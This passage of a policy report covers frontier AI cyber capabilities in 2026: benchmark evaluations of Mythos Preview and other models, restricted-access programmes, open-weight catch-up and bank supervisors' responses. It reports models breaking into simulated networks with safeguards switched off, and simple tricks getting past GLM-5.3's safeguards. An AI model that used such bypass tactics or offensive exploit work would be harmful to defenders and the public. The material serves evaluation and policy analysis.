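After the press reported the meeting, its influence spread well beyond the banks that attended. On 15 April the law firm Sullivan & Cromwell sent its clients a memo, *Treasury Secretary and Federal Reserve Chair Warn Bank CEOs About Cybersecurity Risks* (2026). It advised companies in every industry to keep a complete inventory of their technology, install patches faster, check the security of their software suppliers, limit what an intruder could reach from one machine and improve their detection of break-ins. The firm acknowledged that none of these measures was new, but said they needed attention now because of the size of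 the risk Anthropic had described and the urgency of the meeting. Both reasons rested largely on Anthropic's account, since officials had also been listening to the company.

PYMNTS reports, without naming a source, that officials told the banks to use Mythos to look for holes in their defences. Only Anthropic could give them access to the model, but several US banks were testing it within days, according to Heise's *US government met with AI manufacturers before Mythos preview rollout*. The bank chiefs also could not repair flaws in operating systems and browsers that other companies make. The calendar lists no AI developer or software maker at the meeting.

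Officials dealt with Anthropic separately. Fortune (2026) reported on 17 April that Amodei was due to meet the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles. Four days earlier, Bessent had replied "Of course" when asked whether the Treasury would work with Anthropic, and had described the company's dispute with the Department of War as a specific issue.

### How good was the model at attacking networks?

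When the bank chiefs met, almost all the public evidence about Mythos Preview came from Anthropic. Britain's AI Security Institute published its test results six days later, on 13 April, in *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*.

AISI uses 95 short tasks in four tiers of difficulty. In each task the testers plant a vulnerability in a system, and the model has to find and exploit it to retrieve a hidden piece of text. Before April 2025 no model could complete any task in the expert tier. Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts there. AISI published a later comparison on 30 April, which Aldasoro and colleagues summarise. In it, Mythos Preview scored 68.6% and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released a few weeks after Mythos, scored 71.4%. That gap is too small to rank the two models, because it amounts to less than one task if the four tiers are about the same size.

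Unlike these tasks, which test single skills, AISI's cyber ranges test whole attacks. In the 13 April results, Mythos Preview became the first model to finish "The Last Ones", a 32-step attack on a simulated corporate network, succeeding in three of ten attempts. It completed 22 steps on average, against 16 for Claude Opus 4.6. It did not finish a second range, "Cooling Tower", which includes computers that control industrial equipment. The model got stuck in the office network on the way to those computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial systems.

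A month later, AISI got better results from a newer checkpoint of the same model (a version saved later in its development), which Anthropic had provided. *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests* (Shah, 2026) dates AISI's post about the checkpoint to Wednesday 13 May.

| Model version | AISI's report | Corporate network completed | Industrial control range completed |
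|---|---|---|---|
| Mythos Preview, early version | 13 April 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| GPT-5.5 | 13 May 2026 | 3 of 10 attempts | Never |
| Mythos Preview, newer version | 13 May 2026 | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |

*Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), an analysis by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, identifies the newer version as the one Anthropic gave its partners on 7 April. If so, anyone who assumed AISI's first post described the model already in use at JPMorgan and elsewhere would have underestimated that model.

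The short tasks were becoming too easy to measure the best models, although six of them take a human expert eight hours or more. AISI found that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a tight limit on how much text it could read and write, and GPT-5.5 did the same on five. Both models substantially exceeded AISI's earlier estimates of the trend, but the institute didn't know whether a faster trend had begun.

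The test ranges were still small and undefended, and Mythos Preview still started inside the network, so the results don't show that it could break into a well-run bank. AISI said it could not tell whether the model could attack well-defended systems, and it planned new ranges with monitoring and live responses. Its firm conclusion was that the model could attack small, weakly defended company networks to which an attacker already had access. Many organisations have small, weakly defended networks, including some that supply banks.

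### From known flaws to working exploits

*ExploitGym* (Wang, Schiller and colleagues, 2026) tested exploit-writing on 898 known vulnerabilities in real software. Of these, 520 were in ordinary programs, 185 in the JavaScript engine of Chrome and similar browsers, and 193 in the kernel, or core, of the Linux operating system. For each one, the model got the source code, a description of the flaw and an input that triggered it. It then had two hours to turn the flaw into a way of running its own code without permission.

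Mythos Preview produced working exploits for 157 of the vulnerabilities (about 17%), GPT-5.5 for 120 (about 13%) and Claude Opus 4.6 for 15. The researchers told Epoch AI that perhaps 60–70% of the vulnerabilities can be exploited in this way, which would put Mythos Preview's success rate on those at between 25% and 29%.

Those results came with standard protections switched off. One such protection loads a program into unpredictable places in memory so that an attacker cannot guess where anything is. When the researchers turned such protections on and repeated the successful cases, Mythos Preview's total of working exploits fell from 157 to 45 and GPT-5.5's from 120 to 21. The protections therefore stopped most of the exploits, but 45 is still a lot for software that banks and many others use.

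Other features of the test made the models look weaker than they were. Each model had only one attempt per flaw. In a separate trial with a six-hour limit, Mythos Preview was still adding successes well after the second hour. The headline figures also leave out 69 cases for Mythos Preview and 90 for GPT-5.5 in which the model broke in through a flaw other than the one it was given. The researchers excluded these cases to compare models on the same flaws, but such break-ins would be just as useful to an attacker.

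Employees of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google are among the paper's authors. The academic authors designed the benchmark, and the companies provided access and helped to run some experiments. For the runs that Anthropic carried out, only Anthropic's own software checked whether an exploit had used the right flaw, while models from two companies checked the other runs. This is not ideal, but it probably matters little, because the verdicts of Anthropic's software matched those of human experts in 56 of 58 sample cases. A larger drawback for officials was that the paper came out in May, too late to inform the April meeting.

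### What a success costs

Aldasoro and colleagues base their estimate of $5,000 to $10,000 per attempt on an attack that uses about 100 million tokens, the limit AISI set. Anthropic's announced prices for Mythos Preview were $25 per million tokens the model reads and $125 per million it writes. At those prices, 100 million tokens would cost $2,500 if the model only read and $12,500 if it only wrote. The estimate implies that the model writes between a quarter and three quarters of the tokens, including its reasoning.

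The newer version of Mythos Preview finished the simulated corporate network in six of ten attempts, or about 1.7 attempts per success on average. If an attempt costs $5,000 to $10,000, each success would cost about $8,300 to $16,700. The early version succeeded in three of ten attempts, so each success would cost about $16,700 to $33,300.

This isn't very cheap. AISI estimated in April that a human expert would need 20 hours for the same attack, so $8,300 would pay for an expert who charged about $415 an hour. GPT-5.5 costs about a fifth as much as Mythos Preview, or $1,000 to $2,000 an attempt, according to Aldasoro and colleagues. At three successes in ten, each success costs roughly $3,300 to $6,700, which is less than with the stronger model. An attacker can also run many copies of a model at once, whereas skilled human intruders are scarce.

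Ten attempts are too few to estimate the success rate precisely. With six successes, a 95% confidence interval for the true rate runs from about 26% to 88%, so a success with Mythos Preview could cost anywhere from $5,700 to $38,000. Real attacks would also cost more than simulated ones. The attacker would first have to get into the network, and a failed attempt, which wastes only tokens in a simulation, could alert a bank's security staff and end the campaign. In April 2026, criminals also could not simply buy access to Mythos Preview, because Anthropic chose its users.

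### The charge of exaggeration

Crisanto and colleagues describe a debate in which few participants denied that frontier models would affect cyber risk. The participants disagreed mainly about how quickly and how widely the effects would spread. Sceptics pointed out that attackers rarely need an advanced model, because weak passwords and old, unpatched flaws still let many of them in, as in the Mexican case. On this view, a bank that worries about zero-days may neglect the basic security work that would protect it.

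The objection is right about priorities, but faster exploit-writing also does much of its harm through old flaws, because companies have less time to patch them. All 898 vulnerabilities in ExploitGym were already known. Weak passwords are different, since an intruder who can guess one doesn't need Mythos. Most sceptics would have accepted AISI's advice in April, which was to install updates, control access, configure systems securely and keep good logs. The remaining disagreement was about how much to spend on patching faster.

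Critics also accused Anthropic of stirring up fear to draw attention to its products. Crisanto and colleagues cite a count in which Anthropic used the word "risk" 336 times and "vulnerability" 128 times in 2026, against 30 and 10 for OpenAI. The count is weak evidence, because a company that had found a real danger would use the same words. But Anthropic plainly had something to gain, since it planned to charge for the model once its partners had used up their free credits. It also stood to benefit if officials came to feel that they needed it, because in the week of the announcement a federal appeals court declined to suspend the Pentagon's label.

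Aldasoro and colleagues found that shares in several cybersecurity companies fell sharply after the announcement, apparently because investors expected AI to replace some of the companies' products. The researchers thought the reaction odd, since a more dangerous world should increase demand for security.

Anthropic has a commercial interest in how capable Mythos Preview appears, so evidence from others is useful. AISI, which has no model to sell, produced results that support the claim that Mythos Preview was markedly better than earlier models at carrying out long attacks. The results fit less well with the idea that its abilities were unique, because GPT-5.5 matched the early version of Mythos Preview on AISI's corporate network test. OpenAI sold GPT-5.5 to the public, and no catastrophe followed.

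Safeguards may explain part of that calm. Wang and colleagues ran GPT-5.5 with OpenAI's safety filters switched off, under a programme for approved security researchers. When they repeated their standard instructions with the filters on, every attempt to build an exploit was blocked, usually before the model had done anything. This doesn't prove that the filters would stop a determined attacker, who would try other wording. But it does mean that the absence of a disaster is weak evidence of what the model could do without filters.

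Epoch AI combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks, most of which measure exploit-writing, into a single index. The newer version of Mythos Preview scored about seven months ahead of the previous trend (90% confidence interval: 3 to 13 months), and GPT-5.5 about three months ahead (1 to 5 months). The intervals overlap, but Epoch AI considers Mythos Preview much better than GPT-5.5 at writing exploits. It thinks some early comparisons did not show the difference because they used the weaker version of Mythos or tests on which both models scored near the maximum.

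The evidence on finding flaws is weaker. The number of serious vulnerabilities published by 21 large organisations rose 142% above its 2025 level in April and 262% in May. But Anthropic had promised up to $100 million in free use of the model, and an older model with the same budget might have found many of the same flaws. AISLE, a security start-up, claimed that small, freely available models could recognise several of the vulnerabilities Anthropic had showcased. In curl, a heavily checked program for transferring data, Mythos Preview found one minor vulnerability and raised four false alarms. Curl's lead developer saw no evidence that it did better than the AI tools the project had used before.

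Epoch AI concludes that earlier models were already very good at finding flaws, and that Mythos Preview improves on them at this task mostly by raising fewer false alarms and judging severity better. That alone would save the people who check reports a good deal of time. Epoch AI expects wide access to such models to force organisations to patch much faster. This forecast is based mainly on the exploit results, which are the best-supported part of Anthropic's original claim.

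## April to July 2026: who received the restricted models

Anthropic withheld Mythos Preview from the public, so it had to choose which organisations could use it. A week later, OpenAI offered more permissive versions of its models to people who verified their identity. No law specified who should get access to either company's models, but the White House soon asked for a say in Anthropic's choices.

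### Anthropic picks its partners

On 7 April Anthropic named eleven launch partners for its programme, Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, Apple, Broadcom, Cisco, CrowdStrike, Google, JPMorgan Chase, the Linux Foundation, Microsoft, Nvidia and Palo Alto Networks. It had also given access to more than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software, but did not name them. Choosing organisations whose software is widely used makes sense, because a fix from Microsoft or the Linux Foundation protects everyone who installs the update, including banks that never use the model.

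The announcement invited maintainers of open-source software to apply for access but gave no criteria for admitting other organisations. Partners were to use the model on their most important systems. They could search their code for flaws, test finished programs without seeing the source code, and stage mock attacks on their own networks.

Partners had to share information and good practice only "to the extent they're able". Anthropic made a firmer promise to report publicly within 90 days on what it had learned and any fixes it could disclose. It also gave $4 million to open-source security organisations, whose volunteers could expect to receive many of the new vulnerability reports.

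### OpenAI checks identities

OpenAI had started Trusted Access for Cyber in February. On 14 April, it said in *Trusted access for the next era of cyber defense* (2026) that it was expanding the programme to thousands of individuals and hundreds of teams that defend critical software. Axios' *OpenAI opens powerful cyber tools to verified users* (2026) described this as a shift from restricting what models can do towards verifying who uses them.

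Individuals could pass the basic check by submitting a photo of a government ID, which the company Persona processed. The software developer and blogger Willison (2026) pointed out that the best tools still required a separate application, so the programme was less open than OpenAI's language about democratising access suggested.

Those tools included GPT-5.4-Cyber, a version of an existing model. OpenAI had trained this version to refuse fewer security requests, and it could also analyse programs without their source code. At first, OpenAI gave access only to vetted security companies, organisations and researchers.

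By 7 May, OpenAI offered three levels of access to the newer GPT-5.5. Its *Scaling Trusted Access for Cyber with GPT‑5.5 and GPT‑5.5‑Cyber* (2026) illustrates them with a published flaw in a common web framework. The ordinary model refuses to write an exploit for the flaw and offers safer help, such as a tool that checks whether a system has the vulnerable version. For a verified defender, the model writes a working exploit to try on a test system, but refuses to run it against a live address. Only GPT-5.5-Cyber, which OpenAI offered to selected defenders of critical infrastructure, will run the exploit against a live address.

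OpenAI said that GPT-5.5-Cyber was meant to refuse fewer requests than GPT-5.5, not to be much more skilled. Project Glasswing's members, by contrast, received a model that nobody else could use.

| | Project Glasswing | Trusted Access for Cyber |
|---|---|---|
| Who could join | Organisations that Anthropic chose, plus open-source maintainers who applied | Individuals and teams that verified their identity; the most permissive models went only to vetted users |
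| What they received | Mythos Preview | Fewer refusals from publicly available models, and special versions at the top level |
| Main conditions | Defensive use; organisations joining in June also had to meet Anthropic's security requirements | Authorised defensive work; monitoring for misuse; logins that resist phishing for users of the most permissive models |
| Sharing of findings | With other partners where possible; a public report by Anthropic | Feedback to OpenAI; no stated duty to share with other defenders |

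Neither company's published terms required participants to tell a government or a bank supervisor what they found. If JPMorgan found a flaw in software that other banks also used, Glasswing encouraged it to share the lesson with other partners, but few of those were banks.

OpenAI warned that customers might face limits on the permissive models if they did not let it keep records of their requests, because it could see less of how they used the models. This could also be a problem for banks, which may not want an outside company to hold a record of their weak points.

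### The White House asks Anthropic to wait

The US administration was seeking wider access to Mythos for itself when Amodei visited the White House on 17 April, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic, Trump Officials Meet to Discuss Mythos Access* (2026). But on 29 April an unnamed official said the administration disagreed with Anthropic's plan to give roughly 70 more companies and organisations access, according to Lowenkron and Anderson's *Anthropic plan to expand Mythos access opposed by White House*.

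Officials reportedly had two reasons for blocking wider access, security and computing capacity. Every additional user is another place from which access could leak. David Sacks, an AI adviser to the president, and other officials also believed Anthropic had less computing capacity than its competitors, according to The Decoder's *White House worried about compute limits as it blocks wider access*, which relays a Wall Street Journal report. The existing users included the NSA, so officials may have feared new customers would slow the government's own work.

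Anthropic disputed the second reason. In Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), a spokesperson said that "compute is not a constraint" and that the company was talking with the government about bringing in more organisations. But in May The Irish Times carried a Financial Times report that Anthropic had agreed to a White House request not to distribute Mythos more widely.

None of these accounts mentions a legal power behind the request. But refusing would have been risky for Anthropic, because it was still fighting the Pentagon's supply-chain label in court and the White House was considering an executive action that might settle the dispute. From the end of April, then, Anthropic proposed who should receive Mythos and the US government had something close to a veto.

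### Briefings in place of access

Most organisations with access were American, and companies and regulators elsewhere worried about uneven protection. Many asked Anthropic for the model or at least an explanation of what it could do. According to The Irish Times, the company agreed to give high-level briefings to some of them, including the European Commission, and to brief members of the Financial Stability Board after the board's chair, Andrew Bailey, asked it to.

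A foreign bank without Mythos still benefited when Microsoft or Apple repaired a flaw that the model had found, because it could install the update as soon as US banks could. But it could not use the model to test whether an attacker could combine several minor weaknesses in its network to break in, or to search code that its own staff had written. Large banks have a lot of such code, and software companies will not search it for them.

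A briefing can help a supervisor judge how urgent the problem is and which kinds of system need attention first, but it will not reveal flaws in a particular bank's payment software.

Britain had better information than most countries because AISI had tested Mythos Preview. Yet on 29 May, 52 days after the launch, Bailey said British banks were still waiting to use it. AISI could tell banks how well the model attacked a simulated network, but the banks could not yet use it to look for flaws in their own systems.

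IMF officials warned in May that emerging and developing economies, which often have fewer resources for defence, might suffer disproportionately if attackers looked for the weakest targets.

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that access to frontier models is now a privilege that the producing country's government grants and can withdraw, as foreign users found in June when Anthropic disabled two newer models under a US export control directive. They recommend that other countries negotiate guaranteed access in advance. They also think the danger is mostly in the future, because most intruders still get in through basic security failings.

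### The expansion of 2 June

About a month after the White House's objection became public, Anthropic announced a larger expansion than the one officials had opposed. It extended access to about 150 new organisations in more than 15 countries, after several weeks of work with existing partners, the security industry and the US government (*Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). Each new organisation had to meet Anthropic's security requirements before receiving the model. Anthropic did not explain what had changed the administration's mind, but the requirements would have addressed part of the administration's concern about security.

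The new group added companies in power, water, healthcare, communications and hardware, sectors largely missing from the first group. Anthropic chose organisations whose software would cause catastrophic harm if attackers broke into it. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This test favours suppliers of shared software over individual banks, even large ones.

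Anthropic declined to name the new recipients, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Offers Mythos Model Access to 150 Additional Groups* (2026). The names that became public came from the Financial Times. Crisanto and colleagues cite its report that organisations with access included the New York Stock Exchange, NATO, Samsung, the European Union Agency for Cybersecurity (ENISA) and Swift, the network banks use to send each other payment instructions across borders.

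Swift's inclusion helps banks in many countries because they all depend on its systems. ENISA's access gave the EU an official body that could work with the model directly instead of hearing about it from Anthropic.

TechCrunch's *Anthropic Scales Claude Mythos to Critical Infrastructure in 15+ Countries* repeats the newspaper's list of 14 countries, which came from an unnamed person. The list includes France, Germany, Japan and India, but not Britain. It is incomplete, since Anthropic spoke of more than 15 countries, so British organisations may have been included.

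Published counts of the programme's members differ, mostly because they cover different groups. The eleven named partners and "over 40" others total just over 50, consistent with Anthropic's later figure of "roughly 50 initial partners". Reports of about 40 organisations seem to include only the second group. The plan that the White House opposed would have brought the total to about 120, according to The Next Web's *White House opposes Anthropic’s plan to expand Mythos access to 70 companies*. Anthropic added 150 members in June, bringing the total to about 200, which BNN Bloomberg (2026) also reports. Crisanto and colleagues write that the programme expanded "to around 150", but that is the number added in June.

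### Should a company decide who is defended first?

A week after Anthropic's announcement, and without naming Anthropic, the company's competitor OpenAI objected to selecting recipients. OpenAI did not consider it "practical or appropriate to centrally decide who gets to defend themselves". It wanted objective criteria, such as identity checks, that a company could apply to large and small defenders alike and increasingly automate.

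The objection has some force. Amazon, Google and Broadcom were launch partners in Glasswing and also had deals to supply Anthropic with computing capacity. All three make technology that many others depend on, so there were good public reasons to include them, but outsiders could not check how Anthropic had weighed those reasons against its business interests. Anthropic published no criteria that a hospital or small bank could use to challenge being left out. It accepted part of the point on launch day, when it suggested that an independent body with public and private members might eventually be better suited to such work.

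Anthropic defends restricting access on the grounds that a model that finds security flaws for a hospital will also find them for the hospital's attackers. Wide release therefore protects everyone only if safeguards can tell defenders from attackers. On 2 June Anthropic said that it did not have safeguards strong enough for a model like Mythos and knew of no other developer that did. OpenAI had said in April that its safeguards were good enough for broad release of the models it then had, and that it expected versions of those safeguards to be sufficient for more powerful models.

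The companies thus disagreed more about how well safeguards work than about fairness. They were also talking about different models. GPT-5.5 was weaker than Mythos Preview at writing exploits, so safeguards that were enough for GPT-5.5 might not have been enough for Mythos Preview.

Identity checks do not show what a person intends. A verified security tester can turn dishonest, and a thief can take over a verified account. OpenAI responded by monitoring use and, from 1 June, requiring phishing-resistant logins for individuals using its most permissive models.

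In practice, the two approaches grew more alike. OpenAI limited GPT-5.5-Cyber to a selected group. Later in June, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with cyber safeguards and gave Glasswing members Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model with some of those safeguards lifted. In October, it introduced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify and moved Glasswing members into one of them.

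Even a fair selection would have left most defenders out. Anthropic expected hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and software maintainers to need the most advanced tools, and two hundred members are at most one in a thousand of them. Adding members would not have solved everything either. The first 50 or so partners had found more than 10,000 serious flaws by early June, and Anthropic said that checking, reporting and repairing them was now the bottleneck.

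### How much time restriction buys

Restricted access gives defenders a head start only until another developer releases a comparable model without restrictions. The most likely candidate is an open-weight model. Its developer publishes the weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves, so anyone can download, run and modify it. The developer cannot recall copies, monitor their use or block users, and users can often undo the training that makes the model refuse harmful requests.

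In July, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* estimated that the best open-weight models trailed the best closed ones by four to seven months, down from six to ten months through most of 2025. AISI looked for the earlier closed model that performed about as well as a new open one, then counted the months between their releases. GLM-5.2, which the Chinese company Z.ai released in June, matched Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, on 70 short tasks, a gap of four months. On the simulated corporate network it got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025, a gap of just under seven months.

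In the US, CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) also put the model's cyber skill at about the level of Opus 4.6. AISI considers its network comparison weaker evidence than the short tasks, because it has fewer networks to test on. AISI probably underestimated the open models slightly, since it did not tune its setup for them.

The open models were also cheaper. A full attempt at the network attack cost about $85 with either version of Opus, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with V4-Pro, a model from another Chinese company, DeepSeek. V4-Pro didn't get as far, but an attacker could afford about 70 attempts with it for the price of one with Opus. Safeguards hardly hindered the testers, who asked again when V4-Pro sometimes refused a task.

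If the same lag applied to Mythos Preview, an open-weight equivalent would have appeared between early August and early November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because Mythos Preview was an unusually large advance and open models might take longer to match it. On this rough estimate, British banks had missed between a quarter and two fifths of the head start by the day of Bailey's remark. An organisation that found a flaw on 2 June and gave the software's maker the usual 90 days to fix it would have waited until 31 August to publish it, possibly after the head start had ended. The maker's customers would still have had to install the patch.

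### The test of Kimi K3

The Chinese company Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, a stronger open-weight model, on 16 July and planned to publish its weights by 27 July. The British and American testing bodies, UK AISI and CAISI, examined it together and published the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) on 23 July.

One test, ExploitBench, uses 41 recent flaws in the part of the Chrome browser that runs JavaScript. It gives credit for each stage of an exploit, from making the program crash to running the attacker's code. Kimi K3 scored 32%, against 24% for GLM-5.2, but never reached the final stage. The strongest models reached it for 20 of the 41 flaws on average. The scores understate how much this gap matters to an attacker, because an incomplete exploit seldom gives access to a system.

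Kimi K3 reached step 17 of 32 on average on AISI's simulated corporate network. The leading American models averaged 28.5 steps and GLM-5.2 averaged 11. Opus 4.6 had averaged 16 in AISI's April results, so Kimi K3 was about five months behind on this measure, which is within AISI's range for the lag.

Kimi K3 also completed the whole attack in one of ten attempts, about three months after AISI reported Mythos Preview's first success. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack. One success is too few to estimate the success rate precisely (the 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 45%), but an attacker who can run the model on private computers can keep trying. The testers concluded that Kimi K3 could attack small, weakly defended company networks by itself once somebody gave it a way in.

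The testers switched off the American models' safeguards to measure their full capabilities, so those models would have helped ordinary customers less than the scores suggest. Kimi K3, a model due for free download, helped with the attack without any modification.

### When the head start ended

In September, Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, came closer to Mythos Preview. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026) wrote for Anthropic, in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, that models with similar abilities had "now arrived", five months after Glasswing began. They found that simple tricks got past GLM-5.3's safeguards 64% to 100% of the time in simulated tests but failed against Claude models with safeguards.

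Anthropic has an interest in describing a competitor's model as dangerous, but other evidence supports a similar date. In *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, Epoch AI researcher Barry put GLM-5.3 level with the best closed models of six to seven months earlier. Counting back from September gives February or March, so GLM-5.3 may have fallen slightly short of Mythos Preview. By either estimate, restricting access gave defenders about half a year.

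Moonshot then tried to limit the cyber capabilities of its next release, Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it announced on 23 October. The company removed cyberattack material from the model's training data and training exercises but kept its general coding skills. The Indian Express' *Moonshot curbs hacking ability in new Kimi model as fears grow* quotes the company's aim of not releasing weights that would advance the frontier of cyber capability.

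Constantin (2026), in *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills*, reports that the released model solved 81% of the tasks on Moonshot's test of exploiting real software flaws. A version trained without the cuts to its hacking skills solved 90.5%, and the earlier Kimi K3 solved 33.3%. The cuts removed only about a sixth of the improvement since Kimi K3, probably because much of a model's skill at attacking software comes from its skill at writing it. Anyone with the weights can also train the model on the missing material. Attackers could instead use DeepSeek's open V4.1-Flash, which scored 85.7% on the same test.

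Open-weight models also help defenders, particularly those who cannot get a restricted model. The AI company Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself when OpenAI's models broke into its systems during a test in July. Hugging Face's chief executive, Clem Delangue, argued that systems that stop one attack can fend off millions more, according to The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn’t*. A critic in the same article called this overstated, because a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot.

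Meanwhile, the best closed models kept improving. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reported on 1 December that two OpenAI models, with their safeguards off, had broken into a better-protected simulated network in every completed run. Unlike AISI's earlier corporate network, this one had no route planted for the models to find. Developers can again give defenders early access to models like these, but that will not protect a bank that has not fixed the flaws an open-weight model can already exploit.

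## April to October 2026: what supervisors asked of banks

Financial authorities had no power to decide who received Mythos, but between April and October 2026 they used letters, circulars, taskforces and inspections to press banks to repair their own systems. Nearly all of these measures relied on rules that banks already had to follow.

### Britain's joint statement

The FCA, Bank of England and Treasury issued their joint statement on 15 May. They judged that frontier models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost, and that firms with weak basic security would become more exposed. They wanted firms to act in five areas.

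The first is governance. Boards should understand the risk well enough to set direction. Spending should reflect the risk, particularly where a firm still runs software that its maker no longer supports, because nobody will patch new flaws in it. Firms should also consider whether they have the right insurance.

Firms should be able to rank and fix vulnerabilities faster, more often and in larger numbers, with automation where appropriate. They should also limit the operational risks of working at that speed.

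The third area is outside suppliers. Firms should know which external applications, code libraries and services their networks contain, including open-source software. Without a list of these, a bank cannot tell whether a newly published flaw affects it.

On protection, the authorities asked firms to control access, secure networks and protect data, to limit what an attacker's model can reach. They also suggested automated and AI-enabled defences that could work about as fast as the attacks. Finally, they said firms should be able to respond to disruption and recover quickly, using practices the regulators had published in October 2025.

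The statement set no new expectations, but it has force because of existing operational resilience rules. These require a British bank to set a limit on how much disruption to each important service is tolerable, and to show that it can stay within that limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Suppose a bank has decided that payments must never stop for more than a day, and its plans assume one intruder in one system. After 15 May an examiner can ask why the plans leave out several simultaneous break-ins through newly discovered flaws. The bank needs a better plan to satisfy the same rule, and it can no longer argue that it wasn't warned.

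The statement set no deadline or target for patching, so a bank could patch slowly and still say it was following the statement. CMORG, the group in which British banks and authorities plan for disruption, was more specific in its June guidance. It expected repair times to shrink from weeks to days, and in some cases hours, according to Crisanto and colleagues. The guidance is voluntary, but a bank that still took a month would probably have to explain itself to its supervisor.

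### The ECB sets a date

The ECB went further on 7 July, asking the chief executives of the larger euro area banks it oversees to submit action plans by 31 October. Claudia Buch, who chairs the ECB's Supervisory Board, made the request in *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026). Euronews' *ECB tells Europe's biggest banks to prepare for AI-powered cyber threats* (2026) puts the number of banks at 110.

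Each plan had to set out concrete measures, the money and staff for them, who was responsible and when the work would be finished. In the short term, banks were to patch faster, improve monitoring and check that their suppliers could keep up, starting with systems exposed to the internet. In the longer term, they were to replace outdated technology and divide their networks so that an intruder in one part could not easily reach the rest. Buch advised banks to assume that attackers would get past their outer defences.

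She based the request on the Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), an EU law that already governs how financial firms manage technology risk. She also told banks to deal without delay with weaknesses found in earlier inspections and a 2024 stress test. The law firm A&O Shearman, in *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI-enabled cybersecurity threats*, called the letter a material escalation of supervisory expectations. Most of what the letter asked for was familiar, but each bank now had to put its intentions in writing, and its supervisory team could check progress against them.

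The ECB also tried to free up the specialists who would do this work. It moved the deadline for an annual questionnaire on IT risk from September 2026 to February 2027 and offered to consider changes to inspections case by case. AFME, a lobby group for banks, asked the ECB to cancel the questionnaire and to delay both inspections and the mock attacks that DORA requires. It argued that the people who answer supervisors' questions are often the same people who fix the flaws. The staffing concern is fair, but without inspections, supervisors would have to trust the banks' own accounts of their progress.

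The Bank of England chose a softer approach. Asked about the ECB's letter on the day it came out, the Bank's Andrew Bailey called it "sensible" but said of his own institution's work, "It's not about issuing edicts." He preferred to get people in a room to share what they knew about vulnerabilities, according to CNA's *ECB tells banks to bolster AI cyber defences*, a Reuters report. Euro-area banks had no access to Mythos at the time, according to the same report, so they could not test themselves with the kind of model the ECB was telling them to prepare for.

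By 9 November the ECB was assessing the plans and intended to share good practices with the industry, according to its *Written overview for the exchange of views* (2026). On 20 November, *ECB finds cyber and ICT weaknesses at most EU banks* (Walker, 2026) reported that the ECB's latest annual review had found deficiencies at 92% of lenders and that nearly three-quarters had received poor supervisory scores. These results come from the regular review, so they show how much the plans had to fix but not whether the plans are good.

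### Letters, circulars, taskforces and inspections

Supervisors elsewhere gave similar advice but delivered it in different ways.

| Place | Main instruments | AI developers' part |
|---|---|---|
| Euro area | Letter requesting a plan by 31 October | None in the letter process |
| United Kingdom | Joint statement; voluntary work through CMORG | Not among the types of CMORG member that the Bank of England lists |
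| Australia | Letters from two regulators; nine roundtables | Not named, though important suppliers attended |
| Canada | Email and bulletins | None reported |
| Hong Kong | Circulars from two regulators; taskforce | Not named as taskforce members |
| Japan | Formal request with a guideline of about one month; working group | Anthropic, OpenAI and Google took part |
| Singapore | Meeting with chief executives; taskforce | Not among the named members |
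| United States | Speeches and testimony; guidance from New York State | None reported |
| Germany | Short, targeted IT inspections | None reported |

The Australian Prudential Regulation Authority (APRA), which supervises the country's banks, was among the first to write. Its letter of 30 April (APRA, 2026) mentioned Mythos and stressed timely patching, but drew mainly on a review of large banks, insurers and pension funds in late 2025, before Mythos was public. The review found that many boards were still learning what they needed to know about AI to challenge their managers, and relied too much on suppliers' presentations. APRA threatened stronger supervision and, where appropriate, enforcement against firms that failed to manage AI risks, but said in its press announcement that it was not proposing additional requirements at that stage.

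APRA and the country's markets regulator, ASIC, then held nine roundtables in June and July with more than 600 people from over 380 organisations. Participants wanted boards to decide in advance who could shut down a system or approve an emergency repair, because an attack might leave no time to ask. According to APRA and ASIC's *Resilience at Frontier AI Speed* (2026), Anthropic's post about Mythos had been a "crystallising moment" for many participants. Larger firms arranged workshops for smaller ones. Competition law limits such help, because competitors that share sensitive commercial information or coordinate their purchases may need an exemption.

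In Canada, the Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) emailed firms' heads of technology, security and risk. The email mentioned Mythos and described an accompanying bulletin as "grounded in our existing guidance", according to documents that Reuters obtained and Retail Banker International reported. OSFI's *Frontier Artificial Intelligence* recommends strong basic security, better management of suppliers and automation. Crisanto and colleagues add that OSFI expects boards to receive timely information they can act on. The specialists who received the email do the work but may not control the budget, which is one reason other authorities wrote to chief executives.

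Hong Kong's central banking institution, the HKMA, set out its expectations in a circular of 2 June, *Strengthening Cyber Resilience amid Artificial Intelligence-Empowered Cyber Threats* (2026). It expected banks to review their defences on the assumption that attacks would become faster and more numerous, and to practise recovering from a breach. The HKMA already recommended that banks keep an extra, secure backup of their data, and it asked those without one to reconsider setting one up. The HKMA was also developing a test of how well banks recover after a breach, and planned a first trial with selected banks in late 2026. The securities regulator sent a parallel circular to brokers and virtual-asset platforms the same day, according to Gibson Dunn's *Hong Kong Regulators Call for Strengthened Cyber Resilience Against AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026).
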